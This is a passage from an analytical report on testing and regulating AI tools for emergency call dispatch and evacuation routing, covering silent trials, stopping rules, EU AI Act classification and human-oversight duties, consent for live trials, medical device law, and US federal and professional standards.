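| Who decides | The dispatcher decides each call and can send an ambulance without giving a reason. The shift supervisor can switch the tool off. An independent safety committee decides whether to restart it or move to the next stage, and the supplier has no vote |

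Lee and colleagues also recommend that dispatchers keep the final decision, that centres prepare for incomplete audio and interruptions, and that they record the tool's output and any overrides.

The silent trial is the best time to count dangerous prompts, because most flagged callers still get an ambulance and the crew examines them. Once dispatchers start following the prompts, many of these callers will go to the nurse line and no crew will see them. Even during the trial, the service would have to use hospital records to follow callers whom dispatchers refer to the nurse line on their own judgement.

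Eight dangerous prompts in 3,000 flagged calls give an upper 95% limit just under 0.5%. The test takes three months, and a tool with a true rate of 0.2% would pass it about 85% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.5% would pass about 4% of the time. The limit for subgroups is higher, just under 1%, because their calls are less common. If one flagged caller in ten needs an interpreter, collecting 1,000 such calls takes ten months. Until then, the service could switch the tool off for these callers and use it for others.

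The choice of subgroups is based partly on the review by Juul Grabmayr and colleagues, who report that language barriers delay the recognition of cardiac arrests and that recognition is harder when the caller is not with the patient. They found no study of how callers' own characteristics affect recognition. Dispatch records may not mention accents, so reviewers might have to note them while listening to the recordings.

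The stopping rule should rarely interrupt a good tool. If 0.2% of prompted referrals are dangerous, a block of 1,000 has about a 5% chance of containing five or more. If 1% are dangerous, the chance is 97%.

### Objections to testing in stages

Randomised trials are expensive, as *AI as an intervention* points out, but much of the cost of a dispatch trial goes into connecting the tool and following up patients, which a careful service has to do anyway. Randomly hiding a prompt adds little to that cost. Silent trials can also rule out bad tools before anyone pays for a larger study. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 randomised trials of clinical AI, 70 of which reported positive main results. Such trials are feasible, then, though the success rate may partly reflect which trials get published.

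Another objection is that testing withholds a useful tool from patients. *Transforming sepsis management* raises this problem for trials in which some patients' doctors do not see potentially helpful information. The objection is serious for a cardiac arrest alert, because a hidden alert might have saved someone. But nobody knows before the trial whether the alerts help, and the alerts in the Copenhagen trial produced no clear benefit. The objection is weaker for a tool that diverts callers, since callers whose prompts stay hidden usually get the ambulance they would have received without the tool. Other patients may wait longer, though, because fewer ambulances are free. A stepped introduction adds less delay if the service could not have trained all its staff at once.

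Serious harm may also be too rare for a trial to detect. Suppose dangerous referrals occur in 0.1% of flagged calls when the prompt is hidden and 0.2% when it is visible. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting this doubling would need about 23,500 flagged calls in each group, which would take the hypothetical centre almost four years to collect. Four similar centres could collect them in one year. Researchers can also count more common warning signs, such as nurses ordering urgent ambulances or callers ringing back within an hour, although these may not rise and fall with deaths. Combining sites would not solve the problem for evacuation models, because even many counties together have few large fires.

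Developers may also update a tool before its trial ends. According to *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of 8,532 registered trials, prospective AI trials often evaluate "moving targets". *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released* reports that the experts who developed DECIDE-AI disagreed about changing a tool during an evaluation, because changes can make the results harder to interpret.

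A service can deal with this by deciding beforehand which tests each kind of update requires:

| Update | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A different threshold for prompts | A test on stored calls from the silent trial |
| The same model, retrained on newer calls | A retrospective test and a short silent trial |
| A new model or new speech recognition | A full silent trial and supervised live use |
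| Prompts for more serious conditions | All stages |

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) cites US Food and Drug Administration guidance on similar plans for medical devices. The new version can run silently while dispatchers keep using the old one, so testing need not interrupt the service. This works only if the supplier cannot change the tool without the centre's knowledge. A centre whose tool relies on another company's language model should therefore have a contract that guarantees a fixed version and notice of any change.

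## What European and American rules require

Dispatch services that test their software in stages mostly do so by choice. The European Union's AI Act explicitly covers emergency dispatch, but it does not require developers to run a prospective trial or require a person to approve each decision. Its main requirements for new dispatch tools take effect in December 2027. The Act appears to leave most evacuation routing software outside its strictest rules. In the United States, the federal rules on government use of AI apply to federal agencies, but states, counties and cities run the 911 centres.

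### Dispatch tools in the high-risk class

The EU AI Act allows "high-risk" systems only if they meet requirements on testing, data, documentation and human oversight. Point 5(d) of its Annex III puts software in this class if it evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches or prioritizes police, firefighters or medical aid, or triages emergency patients. The provider, which develops the system and markets it or puts it into service, has most of the duties, and the deployer, which uses the system, has the rest. A region that builds its own tool, as Uppsala did, would be both.

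The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of what the class includes. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, points out. Applied to tools like those in the earlier cases, the draft suggests the following:

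| Tool | Probable class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts like Copenhagen's | High-risk | The draft lists an assistant that listens to calls for signs of life-threatening emergencies |
| A ranking like Uppsala's | High-risk | It sets priority among patients waiting for an ambulance |
| Prompts like Seattle's | High-risk | They classify calls by the response they need |
| Transcription with keywords | Not high-risk | It does not evaluate or classify the call |
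| A forecast of a fire's spread | Not high-risk | It does not decide when or where to send crews |
| A voice agent like New Orleans's | Uncertain | It sorts emergency calls, but its provider could describe the task as detecting duplicates |

Under the draft, a system's class depends on its intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. The class therefore stays the same even if dispatchers can ignore the output, and a supplier cannot avoid the rules by adding a confirm button.

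Providers can still claim an exemption if a system only does a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions or prepares for an assessment. Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, but the European Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly. A tool that recommends what to do in a specific case does more than prepare for an assessment. Systems that profile people cannot be exempt, and profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's health, which Uppsala's ranking appears to do.

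The New Orleans agent is harder to classify because the Act lists detecting duplicates as an example of a narrow procedural task. But if the agent wrongly matches two crashes, it could lead an injured caller to hang up. Work that can affect whether someone gets help should probably not qualify as a narrow procedural task.

Two examples in the draft are hard to reconcile with its rule on human involvement. A program that recommends where to send crews to contain a wildfire is high-risk, even though it only supports staff. A program that helps prioritise firefighters before a probable emergency is exempt, partly because analysts and a commander confirm the result. The second program works earlier and further from the decision, which is a better reason for the exemption than the commander's involvement.

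Suppliers also can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting a product into parts. If a transcription program feeds a triage program and together they influence the decision, the draft treats them as one system. A disclaimer against high-risk uses doesn't help either if the marketing encourages them, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

The EU AI Act may not cover some dangerous software. It applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude programs that only follow rules written by people. London's 1992 ambulance dispatch software, which proposed the nearest ambulance listed as free, might not count as AI under this definition.

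### Approval of each decision, or the ability to step in

Some guides to the Act state that dispatch software may not operate without a human. The wording does not support this. Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*, an online copy of the article on oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider must enable the people in charge, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

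- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

None of these duties requires a person to approve every output. The Act comes close to requiring this for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has some exceptions for law enforcement and border control, and the fifth paragraph of Article 14, as activeMind.legal reproduces it, applies it only to those biometric systems. Dispatch software can therefore have a human in the loop, who approves each output, or on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene.

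The European Commission also states that classifying a system as high-risk does not prohibit it. One of its high-risk examples is a system that automatically triggers the dispatch of crews to a wildfire, which implies that automatic dispatch is allowed if the system meets the requirements.

A system that nobody can supervise would still be hard to reconcile with Article 14. An agent that answers only when every call-taker is busy would need someone else, perhaps a shift supervisor, who could see what it was doing and stop it. Stopping a system also has to be safe. Switching off an ambulance allocation program leaves patients waiting unless staff have another way to find and send vehicles.

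European data protection law separately restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing, unless, for example, national law authorises them and provides safeguards. Refusing someone an ambulance would very probably count as significant. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score was itself an automated decision where a lender relied on it heavily. By the same reasoning, having a dispatcher approve automated refusals might not make the process lawful if the dispatcher approves nearly all of them.

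### What "awareness" of automation bias can achieve

Article 14 of the AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce.

This criticism is persuasive for dispatch. A provider can explain automation bias in a manual and design a screen that makes disagreement easy, but it cannot give dispatchers more time between calls. A service can also undo much of the provider's work by disciplining staff who override the system. The experiments with warnings suggest that awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy for it.

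The provision also does not address staff who underuse correct advice, and greater awareness of automation bias could make them do so more. The duty to help staff interpret the output correctly is more useful here because it covers both too much and too little trust.

### Testing against thresholds set beforehand

Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before they sell it or put it into service. They must use metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand and suited to the system's purpose. Testing in real-world conditions is optional. A developer could therefore set a minimum sensitivity and specificity, test the program on old calls and meet this requirement without a silent trial.

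Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions for use, but the Act does not set the thresholds. Copenhagen's program would probably have passed a sensible accuracy test on its 2014 recordings, but such a test could not have predicted the result of the randomised trial.

Harmonised standards, which are technical documents providers can follow to show that they comply, may eventually make the requirements more precise. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

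Providers of most dispatch tools also assess their own compliance, and no outside body checks it before sale, so the quality of their tests is particularly important. The Act's data requirements help somewhat, because providers have to take account of the place and setting where they intend the system to be used. A supplier that had trained a program only on Danish calls would struggle to justify selling it for calls in Portuguese.

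After sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance under a written monitoring plan, which should catch some cases of drift. If a death may be linked to the system, the provider must report it to the authorities within ten days of learning of it. However, a provider can investigate only the deaths it hears about. If a city does not follow callers after transferring them to a nurse line, as in Seattle, both the provider and the regulator would lack the information they need.

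### The duties of emergency services

Under Article 26, the service that uses the system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the service has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

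Of the four things a dispatcher needs to override the system, this list clearly covers authority. "Support" could reasonably include time and a usable alternative, but neither appears in the article. The article also does not require information independent of the system, and without it even a trained dispatcher with full authority may not notice a mistake.

Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must say who could be harmed, describe the oversight arrangements and plan what to do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. For a dispatch tool, the assessment should identify equity risks like those a technology officer in Seattle raised in 2019.

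The service has to tell people if a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. The article does not specify when they must be told, so a public notice and a message after the call might be enough. Someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision can also ask the service to explain the system's role in it.

EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* (2024) calls the obligations "relatively light" and notes that many of the processes are often already in place. That may be true of record-keeping and training but is less likely to be true of testing, since few published studies of dispatch tools use anything other than old records.

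The July 2026 amendment also relaxed a general duty on staff knowledge. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

### Trials on live calls

Developers who want to test an unreleased tool on live emergencies face conditions that fit emergency calls poorly. Future of Life Institute's *Article 60* states that providers "may" run such tests under a written plan. The article's main conditions are:

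| Condition | Difficulty for a dispatch trial |
|---|---|
| The national authority approves the plan, in some countries by not answering within 30 days | Little, if the plan is ready early |
| The test lasts at most six months, with one possible extension of six more | Rare emergencies take longer to collect |
| Participants give informed consent beforehand | A caller reporting a cardiac arrest cannot stop to read a consent form |
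| Qualified people oversee the test | The service needs staff who are not also answering calls |
| People can effectively reverse and disregard the system's output | A dispatcher can recall an ambulance but cannot make up for a late one |

The time limit would have cut short both existing randomised trials, since Copenhagen's ran for 16 months and the Swedish one for almost four years. A trial large enough to settle whether Copenhagen's alerts improve recognition of cardiac arrest would need about 3,500 cases, so finishing it within a year would take about seven centres of Copenhagen's size.

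Consent is the bigger obstacle. *Article 61*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires participants to consent freely, after receiving clear information, before they take part. Article 60 makes an exception for law enforcement when asking for consent would prevent the test, but not for ambulance services. In the Swedish trial, the researchers informed patients by post afterwards.

It is unclear whether a caller "participates" in a silent trial, in which the output does not affect anyone's care. The Act does not explicitly exempt such trials. It exempts systems that serve only scientific research, but a tool that also helps decide which patient gets the next ambulance hardly fits that description.

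A service could avoid these conditions by waiting until the provider has completed its compliance work and put the tool on the market. It could then randomly show or hide the output under ordinary rules of research ethics, but the strongest evidence would arrive after the tool had gone on sale. Regulators could reduce this problem by confirming that silent trials on emergency calls do not need each caller's prior consent, as long as an ethics committee approves them and the data are secure.

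### When medical device law also applies

A dispatch tool is also a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or predicting disease in a patient. A program that detects a probable cardiac arrest or stroke from a call plausibly has such a purpose, while one that picks the nearest free ambulance does not. Tools that only sort calls by urgency fall between these cases. The European Commission distinguishes triage tools that perform clinical assessment or diagnosis from those that do not, but a ranking based on a patient's probable vital signs is close to the boundary.

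The Medical Devices Regulation places software in a higher class the more harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it. If those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm, the software is in class III, the strictest, which might well include a tool for recognising cardiac arrests.

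With some exceptions, manufacturers of class III medical devices must carry out a clinical investigation, which need not be randomised but has to study the device in people. Medical device law may therefore require evidence from live use for a tool that the AI Act would allow based on tests with old recordings. It also lets researchers in some emergencies obtain consent after including a patient, which Article 61 of the AI Act does not.

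A tool covered by both the AI Act and medical device law goes through the assessment procedure for medical devices, which then includes the AI Act's requirements. The July 2026 amendment allows the Commission to limit overlapping requirements if the product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act.

American law draws a similar distinction. Congress exempted some software that supports health professionals' decisions from medical device regulation, as long as the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An alert that gives no reasons would probably not qualify, and one shown to a call-taker who is not a health professional might not either.

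### Evacuation software under the same rules

Point 5(d) covers the dispatch of emergency services. The European Commission counts organisations that carry out evacuations among these services, so a program that decides where to send rescue teams or buses would probably be high-risk. Telling residents which road to take is not dispatch, and neither the examples for point 5(d) nor those for road traffic include public evacuation routing.

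The road-traffic entry covers only AI that serves as a safety component in managing traffic. Under the draft guidelines, it applies only if the user is a road authority or operator of traffic systems that its government has formally identified as critical. The draft treats a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not one that analyses traffic flow without directly changing anything.

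| Evacuation software | Point 5(d) | Road-traffic entry |
|---|---|---|
| Sends rescue teams or buses | Probably | No |
| Changes signals or reverses lanes during an evacuation | No | Probably, if a critical road authority uses it |
| Recommends which districts should leave | Probably not | No |
| Plans exit routes before a fire | No | Probably not |
| Gives drivers routes on their phones | No | Probably not |

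Most evacuation routing therefore seems to fall under neither entry. A broader reading is possible, because under the amended Act a component is safety-related if its failure would endanger people. But the component must still be part of the management and operation of road traffic, and a navigation app on a private phone is not obviously part of that.

This gap is hard to justify by risk, because a wrong recommendation about an exit road could send hundreds of cars towards a fire, while a wrong ranking in a queue of less urgent patients may delay one ambulance. The Commission can add uses to Annex III under certain conditions. Addleshaw Goddard reports that in May 2026 the Commission considered changes premature, although it was watching proposals to widen the entry on critical infrastructure. Adding evacuation routing would oblige providers to define and document their tests, though it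 would not create the missing evidence.

### When the European duties begin

The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending law, the main dates are now:

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Dispatch tools under point 5(d) | 2 December 2027 |
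| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Tools for public authorities that were already in use or on the market | 2 August 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly |

It is unclear when the Act's requirements start to apply to a tool that is both a medical device and a dispatch system. A literal reading of the Act suggests the earlier date, because Annex III also covers the tool. But the draft guidelines seem to give the product rules precedence, which would mean August 2028.

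The 2030 date matters most for existing services. Copenhagen has used its program since 2020, and a public authority in the same position could keep its tool for almost three years after the rules begin for new tools. An update may end this grace period, but only if it significantly changes the design. Retraining the same model on newer calls, as the Swedish researchers did, might not count as a significant change. Replacing the speech recognition or adding prompts for more serious conditions would be more likely to count.

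Since August 2026, European rules have required providers of AI systems that talk to people to make sure the system discloses that it is AI, unless this is obvious. A European voice agent for non-emergency calls would therefore normally have to identify itself as AI.

### Rules for American centres

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that safety-critical functions in emergency services and traffic control are high-impact. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and provide suitable human oversight. Agencies had a year to comply, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements.

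The memorandum binds federal agencies. FEMA would have to follow it if it used a high-impact evacuation model, but Seattle's fire department and the agency that runs New Orleans's 911 centre do not have to. Its list of uses seems to cover evacuation software more readily than the EU's does. Both the memorandum and the AI Act require testing, but neither requires a randomised trial.

Few, if any, state laws appear to set accuracy or oversight requirements specifically for AI on 911 calls, but general laws can apply. Since January 2026, for example, Texas has required government agencies to tell consumers when they are interacting with an AI system, even if this is obvious. That would cover a voice agent on a county's non-emergency line, but not a prompt that only the dispatcher sees. Local rules such as Seattle's surveillance ordinance may go further.

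The professional associations' standards are voluntary unless a state, a contract or the centre itself makes them binding. NENA's call-processing standard of 2020 recommends answering 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds and 95% within 20. Checking calls against these targets could show whether a voice agent shortens the queue, but not whether it understands callers. A joint APCO and NENA standard from 2015 recommends that centres review at least 2% of their calls for quality. If New Orleans's agent answers about 100,000 calls a year, that would mean reviewing 2,000. If reviewers found no serious mistakes in those calls, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of serious mistakes would be about 0.15%, or 150 calls a year.

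### Whether oversight duties legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. People often cannot detect an algorithm's mistakes, so the rules create a false sense of security. They also allow an agency to adopt a poor system because a person makes the final decision, and to blame that person when the system fails. Green proposed requiring agencies to first justify using the algorithm and show evidence that people can oversee it, and then submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

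Parts of this argument fit the earlier cases well. Seattle's officials answered concerns about the prompts by stressing that dispatchers make the decisions, although the city could not say what happened to the callers. In Los Angeles, blaming the countywide alert on the staff who pressed the button would not have fixed the fault.

The AI Act's defenders can reply that it requires more than human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes the passage under which oversight should address risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy, data quality and risk management. The rule that human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class also prevents one outcome Green worried about, in which a risky system becomes acceptable because a human is nominally involved.

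Removing people would not solve the problem either. London's allocators corrected many wrong proposals until managers took away their means of doing so. A better reply to Green is to measure whether oversight works, which is close to what Green proposed. A regulator could accept a checklist showing that a stop button and a training course exist, but it would reveal little about how dispatchers respond to a wrong prompt. An experiment with recorded calls and a few planted errors would reveal much more, though it would cost more. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", so a regulator could reasonably ask for such results, although the article does not oblige a provider to produce them.
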